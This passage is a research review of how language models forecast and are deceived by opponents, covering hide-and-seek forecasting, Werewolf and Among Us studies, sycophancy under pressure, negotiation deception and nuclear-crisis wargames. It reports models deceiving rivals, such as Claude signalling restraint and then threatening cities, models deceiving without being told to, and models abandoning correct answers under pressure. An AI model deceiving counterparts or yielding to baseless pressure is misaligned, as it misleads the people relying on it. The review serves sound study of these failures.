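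Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on examples of good moves. Against one of the more sophisticated programs, its average result over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Another version of the training also improved play, but the model's forecasts remained poor. On recorded games, their mean squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, whereas always forecasting 50% would have given an error of 0.052.

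This error measures the squared gap between the forecast and the program's true probability, so unlike a Brier score, it excludes the randomness of the program's actual move. If the program has a 70% chance of going left, a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.04 on this measure but an average Brier score of 0.25.

A model can get better at hide-and-seek without making better forecasts. The seeker should go left whenever the opponent is more likely than not to go left, so a forecast of 95% leads to the same move as the correct 55%. The difference matters when the stakes are uneven, as in a decision about whether to strike first. Winning at hide-and-seek is therefore weak evidence that a model could be trusted with that decision.

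GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar weakness. When Xie and colleagues asked it what the opponent expected it to do, its error was 0.027, about twice that of a constant guess. When they gave it the opponent's true expectation at 54 decisions, the error in its forecasts of the opponent's move fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action 96% of the time instead of 67%. So GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief about the opponent but had trouble forming one.

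GPT-5.4 also relied on supplied beliefs when they were wrong. It made worse choices with scrambled beliefs than with its own reported beliefs, which suggests that a rival who planted false beliefs in a model's briefing could do real harm.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) makes a similar test possible in negotiation. Its simulator infers the other side's limits and urgency from that side's offers and words, and can give the model a summary. If the model still negotiates badly with the summary, the problem is how it uses that information.

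### Training a model to forecast an opponent

Training on the opponent's true probabilities produced much better forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the chance of each next move and tested it on unseen recorded games. In the table, the typical error is the root mean squared error. The last four rows come from later sets of games.

| Forecaster | What it knew about the opponent | Mean squared error | Typical error |
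|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | history and type of program | 0.081 | 28 points |
| Always saying 50% | nothing | 0.059 | 24 points |
| Qwen after this training | history and type of program | 0.010 | 10 points |
| The same trained model | history and type of program | 0.012 | 11 points |
| The same trained model | history only | 0.052 | 23 points |
| Further training, always told the type | history only | 0.049 | 22 points |
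| Further training, told the type half the time | history only | 0.034 | 18 points |

The trained model was accurate when it was given the type of program it faced and how that program was set up. Without this information, its error rose more than fourfold. A government forecasting a rival would usually lack this information, since it can watch the rival's actions but doesn't know the rules behind them.

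Leaving the description out of half of the further training examples cut the error by almost a third compared with always including it. Forecasts improved for the two more sophisticated kinds of learning program but got worse for the simplest. For the most sophisticated kind, the results were too weak to show that the model beat a constant guess.

Xie and colleagues have not yet tested these forecasts in live play, only on recorded games, where a forecast can't affect what happens next. In a live game, a better forecast changes the model's move, the opponent learns from that move, and the model soon faces histories unlike those it trained on (distribution shift). Another of their training runs rewarded accurate probabilities, and the parts of the model's answers agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But on new games played by the updated model, its forecasts were worse than a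 constant guess. They suggest distribution shift as a possible cause, because the training had reused games collected earlier.

*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a model's beliefs during live play, in bargaining and in a five-round version of Kuhn poker. The game secretly assigns each player a persona, such as a style of betting. The model guesses the opponent's persona, acts, and receives a reward if the opponent's next observed behaviour is more likely given that guess. The method doesn't need to reveal the true persona, which would be an advantage with real rivals. During training, the model got better at identifying personas, and it earned more than a version trained only to choose actions. When playing second, it earned an average reward of 0.32 in bargaining and 0.09 in poker, compared with 0.20 and 0.03 for the other version.

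The researchers then replaced the trained model's guesses with random personas or with the true ones. Across the two games and both roles, the model's own guesses gave 23% to 80% of the improvement that the true personas gave over random ones. The guesses were therefore useful in live play as well as on recorded games.

*EpiAgent* measures how often the model names the right persona, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated. All the players it faced were built on the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the training uses that model to estimate how an opponent with a given persona would behave. Those estimates could be wrong for an opponent that reasons differently.

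The training signal has another weakness when an opponent is patient. It rewards beliefs that predict the next observation, but a quiet month is weak evidence of whether a rival wants a bargain or is preparing for war. If quiet is even slightly more likely with a peaceful rival, then every month until an attack, the reward favours the belief that the rival is peaceful.

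## Experiments in which the counterpart deceives or pressures the model

A rival can deceive a model by staying quiet until it attacks. Others try to influence the model directly by lying to it, telling it only the convenient facts, or repeatedly insisting that it is wrong. Researchers have tested these three direct methods, but they have usually measured how often a model gives way and have rarely compared its probabilities with the truth.

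### Three ways to move a belief

First, a counterpart can give the model false evidence. Suppose a model thinks a rival is equally likely to be resolute or bluffing, and the rival threatens war. If 90% of resolute rivals and 60% of bluffing ones would make this threat, the chance that the rival is resolute rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A model that assumed bluffing rivals never make this threat would put the chance at 100%. The absence of a threat would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

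A rival can also mislead by choosing which truths to reveal. Suppose a strong rival has eight of its ten brigades ready for battle and a weak one has two. If inspectors pick a brigade at random and find it ready, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the rival is strong from 50% to 80%. If the rival picks the brigade, they should stay at 50%, because either type can show them a ready one.

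Repeating a threat to apply pressure adds no evidence if resolute and bluffing rivals are equally ready to do it, so the estimated probability that the rival is resolute should stay at 60%. A model that treated each repetition as new evidence would reach 88% after five threats.

Being deceived is different from being miscalibrated. Suppose that out of 50 resolute rivals and 50 bluffers, 45 of the resolute rivals and 30 of the bluffers make a threat. A model that gives each of these 75 rivals a 60% chance of being resolute is calibrated, even though it considers the 30 bluffers more likely to be resolute than not. If bluffers then learn to threaten 90% of the time, only half of the threats come from resolute rivals, and a model that still says 60% is overconfident. It has misjudged how often rivals bluff, and no single crisis would reveal that. A model can also hold a true belief with the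 wrong confidence, for example if it is 95% sure that a resolute rival is resolute after seeing only one threat.

### Detecting lies in social games

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, in which two of the eight players were secretly werewolves. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players rated how suspicious they found it.

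The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the werewolves lied. Its abstract puts the rate at 31% of turns, but its breakdown by role lists 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive, or 76%. In the same breakdown, ordinary villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, though they had far less to hide. The study treats these self-reports as the truth, so it can count a villager's cautious omission as deception and miss a lie that a werewolf labels honest.

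The overall detection figures don't match the paper's own counts of right and wrong judgments either. The last column below shows what a player would score by calling every statement deceptive.

| | As reported | From the counts | Always "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accusations that were right (precision) | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Share of deceptive statements caught | 48% | 57% | 100% |
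| Overall accuracy | 52% | 57% | 72% |

The 72% precision is roughly what players would achieve by flagging statements indiscriminately, because about 70% of the statements were deceptive. The suspicion ratings had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58, barely better than chance, and Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.29, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Players flagged 58% of omissions, 40% of fabrications and 51% of the statements that speakers called truthful, which contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' claim that players miss omissions and catch fabrications.

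The players were somewhat better at identifying werewolves than at identifying false statements. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. The villagers still won only 10 of the 100 games.

A larger and more recent study had more encouraging results. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) used 21 models to run more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify hidden impostors. The players stated their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, and the thesis describes these beliefs as well calibrated. Larger open models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving.

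That is the best evidence so far that models can stay calibrated while someone lies to them, but the liars were bad at lying. By the thesis's measure of deception, none of the 21 models deceived effectively when it played against copies of itself, and impostors who won did so mainly by surviving. The calibration charts also pool the models, so a badly calibrated one could go unnoticed. In Karpov and colleagues' games of Mafia, where the deceivers usually won, confident players were overconfident by 28 points.

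### Whether models believe what they are told

People tend to assume that a statement is honest unless something makes them suspicious, which psychologists call truth bias. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found truth-bias rates of 67% to 99% in early language models, often higher than in people. A later comparison found rates of 59.3% for reasoning models and 71.0% for other models, though the gap varied between models.

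Truth bias can work well when most statements are honest. If nine in ten are honest, a judge who believes everything is right 90% of the time. The bias becomes a problem when a model applies it in a dispute with a rival who gains by lying.

Truth bias may give liars less of an advantage than it seems to. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested how well people could reword statements to fool an automated lie detector. It reports that they made lies pass as truth in 52.7% of attempts and truth pass as lies in 52.2%. If the detector had a strong truth bias, making lies pass as truth should have been much easier than the reverse.

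### Negotiating with someone who misleads

Bargainers often tell selective truths. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of identical models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's limit. In one such trial, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A Bayesian buyer would learn little from this claim, since a seller with almost any limit might make it.

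An AI judge rated the informed side's honesty between 1.01 and 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, credulity was mostly below 2. So the models were somewhat more trusting when the other side knew more than they did, which is when misleading claims are most dangerous.

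Yet the misleading side got the worse deal. Uninformed buyers took between 58% and 70% of the available gains, apparently because they opened with extreme offers and the informed sellers made concessions. That result is weak evidence about the buyers' beliefs, because a buyer can be fooled about the seller's limit and still bargain hard. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, so the study can't show whether the buyers were calibrated.

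*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in a four-player conquest game with secret objectives and private, non-binding deals. Judging by the models' private reasoning, a mixed group of six models sent deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.2%. When models closed a deal, they accepted the first proposal without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people.

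A model can accept a deal without believing the other player's promises. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first proposals even more often, 79.8% of the time, but won about as many games as people did. Instructions to deceive raised the mixed group's win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, but instructions to bargain harder raised it almost as much, to 30.9%. The deceivers' gain therefore isn't a reliable measure of how gullible their opponents were.

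Models can also identify a deceiver without benefiting from it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) placed a covert saboteur among five parties who negotiated repeatedly and needed four votes for a deal. The parties identified the saboteur within a few games, but agreements became more common, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the instructions explained how to use trust in decisions. The saboteur's goal was to block every deal, so each game supplied more evidence against it. A rival that kept small promises and then broke a large one would not supply such evidence until it was too late.

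### Pressure without evidence

To separate good judgment from stubbornness, researchers have to challenge a model both when it is right and when it is wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way, using questions that each model answered consistently. A simulated user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or named a textbook without saying what was in it.

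The two GPT-6 models gave up a right answer in at most 25% of conversations, the three small Ministral models in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. When the user was right, every model except the GPT-6 models changed its answer at least 79% of the time. Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well between the two situations. Their results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.90, compared with less than 0.74 for DeepSeek and the Ministral models. Llama changed its answer so consistently that Basta and colleagues could not estimate its discrimination.

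More forceful wording had little effect overall, though it made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede. Citations had more effect, making five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling correction from manipulation. The cited books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real books could have used the citations to tell the two apart more accurately. A rival may likewise influence a model more with a forged document than with a more forceful threat.

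Pressure from other models has a similar effect. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that, averaged over 23 models, one peer giving a wrong answer reversed 11.2% of correct answers on a broad exam, and four peers reversed 22.8%. Peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive than those that only stated an answer. But giving way to four peers may be reasonable if they reached their answers independently rather than all copying one source.

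Telling models to resist pressure can make them ignore corrections. Basta and colleagues instructed models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. This reduced how often Llama gave way to a user who claimed authority from 97% to 11% when the user was wrong, but also from 99% to 38% when the user was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same trade-off. The four models it tested abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected between 40% and 65% of their wrong ones when given genuine evidence. Attributing the same evidence to the user made the models less likely to accept it.

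A model that gives in during conversation may still refuse to take a prohibited action. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had seven models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five of them, including Llama, never made an unverified change in 960 conversations each. However, the rule was explicit and the system reported whether the check had succeeded, while a government deciding whether to trust a ceasefire rarely has such clear guidance or information.

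### How confidence changes under criticism

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's change in confidence with the exact Bayesian update. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it which latitude another model had supposedly chosen and how accurate that model was. They measured Gemma's confidence from rescaled token probabilities.

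Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence changed after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. A change that large would lower the confidence in this example to about 37%. Agreeing advice changed Gemma's confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

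| Adviser's accuracy | A Bayesian switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never switches | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row shows pressure without evidence, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question does no better than guessing. Even so, Gemma usually dropped answers it had given with up to 77% confidence.

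When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice changed that answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. With the first answer visible, its final confidence was also 21 points too high even without any advice. This resistance to change disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model. Whether a model accepts a rival's denial too easily may therefore depend on whether its earlier assessment is still in the conversation.

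An ordinary calibration test would have missed both effects. Kumaran and colleagues report an average error of 0.001 when the model received no advice and could not see its first answer, and they call it almost perfectly calibrated. That figure compares the model's final confidence with its initial confidence, and positive and negative errors can cancel. Its expected calibration error, measured against the right answers, was 0.09. This is fairly good, but the model was still vulnerable to worthless advice. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, though both models are now old.

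A model's stated confidence can shift even when nobody disagrees with it. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested four models on general, medical and legal questions after altering the wording of the questions or instructions. Some changes preserved the meaning and others added irrelevant words, so neither kind gave the models a reason to revise their confidence. Average confidence still fell by up to 30%, and in the worst case every originally correct answer changed. Most of the defences they tried either didn't help or made the problem worse. These are maximum effects, from changes chosen to lower confidence, and the models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They show that low stated confidence may reflect tampering rather than missing evidence.

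Falling confidence can also warn that a model is about to be persuaded. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) put six models through several rounds of persuasion and found that confidence declined gradually before a model changed its stated belief, so someone monitoring it could step in. However, asking the models for their confidence made them easier to persuade, and the smallest model made 82.5% of its changes in the first round, which leaves little time to react.

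### Whether well-calibrated models are harder to move

None of these studies measures both calibration on questions asked without pressure and resistance to pressure across a range of models, so they can't show whether the two are correlated. Kumaran and colleagues come closest. They found that Gemma was less likely to change answers it held with more confidence, but this doesn't establish that a better-calibrated model would resist pressure better than a worse-calibrated one.

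Studies disagree on whether more accurate models are better at resisting pressure. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found weaker models easier to persuade, but in Basta and colleagues' tests a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave in more often than a Ministral model with 3 billion. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages where they were more accurate. This may be partly because they had more correct answers to abandon in those languages.

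Models also shouldn't simply resist changing their answers. A calibrated model that is 60% sure should change its mind on fairly modest evidence, and one that never did would become badly calibrated as evidence came in. A useful study would compare each model's ECE on questions asked without interference with how well it distinguishes good reasons to change its answer from bad ones. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the two measures would take about 29 models, more than the 23 in the conformity study.

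Such a study would need several kinds of challenge. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), rewording the same pressure made three small models give way less often, by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found almost no relation between how models ranked for sycophancy when a user stated an opinion and how they ranked when a user disputed the answer. The type of question also matters, since *Reasoning or Rambling?* and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) both found models easier to sway on subjective questions than on objective ones. A rival's intentions are a matter of fact, but because there is no answer to look up, a model may treat them more like a matter of opinion. If so, a test on trivia would make the model look harder to sway than it is.

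## Simulated crises between language models

The deception experiments mostly recorded whether a model gave way, and rarely what it predicted its counterpart would do next. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and predict each other's action on every turn. This is the closest test so far of beliefs about a rival's intentions and resolve, because the rival also wrote down its private reasons for each move. The published results show how far off the predictions were, but not how well the models estimated their chance of being wrong.

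### How the simulation works

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two fictional countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons, and the other has a larger army and a leader whom the briefings call unpredictable.

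On each turn, a model first assesses the situation, including how credible its rival is. It then predicts the rival's next action and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announces an intended action (its signal) and chooses its actual action, which may be different. The two sides move simultaneously, and neither sees the other's signal until the next turn. A false signal therefore can't mislead a rival about the current turn, but it can affect what the rival expects later.

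The actions form a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each option has a number that the models don't see. The table lists some of the options.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
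| 250 | Nuclear test as a demonstration |
| 350 | Nuclear threat against the rival's forces |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Nuclear threat against major cities |
| 950 | Final warning |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The side with the higher action gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Each model sees its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the rival's nuclear action went far beyond its signal, the model also gets a separate note about it that lasts longer. The note loses about 15% of its weight each turn, so about a fifth of the weight is left after ten turns.

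The simulation also includes accidents. When a model chooses an action at 125 or above, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the action rises by one to three steps. Only that model is told the rise was accidental.

### What the forecast errors measure

The table shows how far each model's predictions were from its rivals' actions, in points on the ladder. Bias is the average of actual minus predicted values, so a positive figure means rivals went further, on average, than the model predicted.

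| Forecaster | Forecasts | Mean error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The main text presents these errors as results from the games without deadlines, while the appendix presents them as results from all 21 games. The appendix seems to be right, because the errors cover about 650 forecasts. Two forecasts on each of the 329 turns across all 21 games would make 658, while the nine games without deadlines, which lasted 21.6 turns on average, would give only about 390. The paper therefore has no separate error figures for the games with deadlines, where it claims that forecasting failed.

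Claude's bias was close to zero because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. It underestimated its rivals less often than GPT-5.2 did, but by more. When Claude guessed too low, it was off by 172 points on average, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2 and 179 for Gemini. Dividing each model's average shortfall over all forecasts, calculated from the table, by these figures gives the share of its forecasts that were too low. For GPT-5.2, the average shortfall is (97 + 43) / 2 = 70 points, and 70 / 135 is about 52%. The same calculation gives 23% for Claude and 26% for Gemini.

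Mean error, bias and the rate of severe underestimates don't measure calibration, because calibration depends on how confident the model was. Suppose a rival launches a conventional assault (80) on nine turns out of ten and threatens cities (850) on the tenth. A forecaster that predicts 80 every time with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its mean error is 77 points, its bias is +77, and it severely underestimates the rival 10% of the time. If it had claimed 99% confidence, it would have been overconfident with the same three figures. GPT-5.2's 11% rate of severe underestimates could therefore occur whether or not the model was well calibrated.

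The ladder's numbers also make some serious mistakes look small. A model is only 50 points off if it predicts a final warning and its rival attacks the model's capital, and 97 points off if it predicts a diplomatic protest and the rival starts an all-out conventional war. But it is 400 points too low if it predicts a tactical nuclear strike and the rival only threatens cities, even though the rival has used no weapon.

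The three models also faced opponents of unequal difficulty. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for 40 turns and supplied 80 of its about 280 forecasts, and neither side ever went above 125. The paper doesn't compare the models with a simple baseline, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action.

Payne collected confidence ratings but doesn't report how accurate the forecasts were at each confidence level. He has published the code and full results, so other researchers could calculate this. The most useful check would be to count how many of the nearly 60 severe underestimates were made with high confidence. Since "high" isn't a probability, the data could show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not whether "high" corresponds to 70% or 95%.

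Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest error here, although it was among the worst-calibrated models on ConfidenceBench. This is only a hint that a model can read rivals well without being well calibrated on factual questions, since it comes from one model and two different measures.

### Deadlines and a reputation for restraint

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed.

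A player that is behind loses little by waiting if it can recover later. On the last turn it can't recover, so a strike may look better than certain defeat. GPT-5.2 gave this reason on turn 15 of a contest over minerals before it launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Claude had predicted a conventional assault, citing five turns of perfectly consistent behaviour, but the list of recent moves only showed five turns.

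The paper describes three similar failures.

| Scenario | Forecaster | Predicted | GPT-5.2 chose | Result after any accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral contest, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | 80 | 450 | 450 |
| Military standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | 250 | 850 | 850 |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | 350 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Threat to the regime, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | 100 | 725 | 1,000 |

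In two of these games, the forecasting model had identified the danger. In the standoff, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack. Payne concludes that the models recognised the danger but could not incorporate it into their forecasts.

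This conclusion goes too far, because the models could name only one action. If Gemini thought another threat was 60% likely and an attack 40% likely, it was right to predict a threat. The regime game is a clearer failure, since Gemini dismissed a threat of all-out nuclear war as a bluff and decided to call it. Expecting the worst was also dangerous. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini took GPT-5.2's repeated warnings as cover for a real attack and launched its own on turn 4, the only time any model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

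A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about the last turn. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that a rival will hold back on every turn of twenty games, each lasting 15 turns. The rival holds back on all 280 earlier turns but strikes on the last turn of fifteen games. It has held back on 285 of 300 turns, or exactly 95%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. But on the last turns the rival held back only 25% of the time, and the forecaster had still given a 95% chance.

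Both players knew about the deadline, so they could have reasoned that earlier restraint was weak evidence of what would happen on the last turn. But the paper illustrates this failure with selected games and doesn't show how often predictions of last-turn restraint were correct. Over a whole game, discounting GPT-5.2's threats may have been reasonable, because it made 241 conditional threats in the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to follow through.

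Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation in the regime game. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). On turn 19, it signalled several tactical strikes (725) and chose the same action, but Gemini couldn't see the signal in time. An accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. The approaching deadline explains the change without any plan to deceive, and Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had one, but its record of restraint would have misled Gemini either way.

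### Deliberate deception and loss of control

The evidence of deliberate deception is stronger for Claude. When its action was below 200, it matched its signal 84% of the time and exceeded it 3% of the time. Its action exceeded its signal 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. In one game, it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened cities (850). *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's essay about the study, quotes Claude explaining that its rival probably expected restraint and that a sudden escalation would exploit this mistake.

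Rivals don't seem to have learned to distinguish players that go beyond their signals from players that fall short of them. They rated Claude's signals as highly credible 51% of the time and GPT-5.2's 52% of the time, although Claude went at least 50 points beyond its signal on 18% of turns and GPT-5.2 did so on 10%.

The contrast between Claude's small and large actions is partly a result of sorting the data by the action taken. If a player chose its signal and its action by separate coin tosses, each between 100 and 600, none of its actions at 100 would go beyond the signal, but half of those at 600 would, even though the player had no strategy. Claude's 84% match at low levels shows that it wasn't playing at random.

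Accidents may account for more of the apparent deception. Across all three models, about 105 actions went at least 50 points beyond their signals, and 46 accidents each raised an action by at least 50 points. The paper doesn't specify whether its deception rates use the action a model chose or the one that resulted, but its record of GPT-5.2's last turn in the regime game lists the result, 1,000. If the rates also use resulting actions, as many as 44% of the apparent deceptions were accidents. The same uncertainty affects the forecast errors, since an accident can make a good prediction look like a severe underestimate.

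GPT-5.2 once attributed Claude's habit of escalating further than it had signaled to "poor self-calibration". It wrote that Claude either didn't foresee how others would read its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne calls this pure projection, arguing that GPT-5.2 valued restraint too much to imagine a rival exceeding its signals on purpose. If Payne is right, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rival's rationality, whereas the models that predicted people's gambling choices overestimated how rational people are.

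However, losing control was a real possibility in a game with accidents. Elsewhere, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would skip steps on the ladder when that suited it, which is much closer to Payne's view. A single remark is weak evidence of what the model generally believed.

Scoring the forecasts wouldn't show whether GPT-5.2 thought Claude was deceptive or had trouble controlling its forces, because both views imply that Claude will go further than it says. But the two views would justify different policies. A government could set up a hotline with a rival that has trouble controlling its forces, but a deceptive rival could use it to lie.

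The models also made the reverse mistake and read accidents as deliberate. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival about one. After an accident escalated one of Claude's actions, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation. A calibrated player that knew the accident rule would have allowed that the action might be an accident.

### Scripted crises and a small sample

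Twenty-one games are too few to establish much about individual models. If deadlines had no effect, a difference in wins at least as large as GPT-5.2's, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

The games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In the regime scenario, players read in the prompt that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. In the first-strike scenario, they read that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 attacked in that scenario on turn 5 of a possible 15, so an approaching deadline can't explain the attack. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

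*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a design that could separate them. It gives nine models the same history of a simulated crisis, varies only the language of the prompt, and has them choose an action on round 10. Researchers could instead vary only the deadline and ask the models what the rival will do next. The study also found that several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the decision was a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a game may therefore not show what it would advise if asked directly.

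The briefings also supplied some of the beliefs that Payne credits to the models. He quotes GPT-5.2 describing Gemini's leadership as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk, and says such judgments emerged organically. But GPT-5.2 wrote this on turn 3, and the briefing on that country's leader uses nearly the same words, so GPT-5.2 was repeating the briefing rather than inferring anything from Gemini's behaviour.

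Rules that award territory for stronger action encourage escalation. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, and 95% of the games reached 450 or above. A model that forecasts well under these rules may forecast poorly against a government that fears nuclear war and can compromise.

Some of the paper's figures also need checking. It gives two counts of comeback victories, twelve (35% of games) and eight (38%), but twelve is 35% of about 34 games, and the study had only 21. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed. The three models are no longer their companies' newest. No people played under the same rules, so nobody knows whether a human player would have predicted GPT-5.2's last-minute attacks.

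Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a more basic objection in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, arguing that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who make decisions in real conflicts. They also suggest that models escalate so readily because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and because governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others.

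If they are right, a model that learned from these texts might overestimate a real government's resolve. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals, and Gemini tended to overestimate its own. Correcting either model based on its errors there could make that model's forecasts of human leaders worse.

### Other wargames with language models

Earlier wargames mostly measured how aggressively models behaved. According to Payne's summary, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which twelve later models sometimes took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. Stronger reasoning didn't prevent this. These findings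 don't show whether the models' beliefs about the other side were accurate.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, responded strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. A model with that last weakness would make much the same forecasts for a cautious rival as for a reckless one, so its forecasts would have little discrimination even if they were calibrated on average. The models in Payne's games did describe their rivals differently, but the briefings had already given the two leaders different characters.

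*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from a database of more than 400,000 recorded wargames between people and AI programs. A set of 420 questions tests whether a model can identify an opponent's psychological traits, type of decision-making and behaviour towards risk and reward. Because these opponents aren't copies of the model, it can't do well just by assuming they think as it does.

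Another part of the benchmark tests whether models understand the battlefield. People scored 79.9, and the best of the four models scored 58.2. On overall analysis of the situation, people scored 85.9 and the best model 37.5. These models are now old and had to interpret images, but the gap shows another way to misjudge a rival. A model that misreads where the rival's forces are may misunderstand what the rival is trying to do, even if it understands people well.

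League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes escalation in these games. They ran their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The cause also matters for forecasting, because if the rules or the prompt produce the escalation, a model that predicts it may have learned about the game rather than about its opponent.

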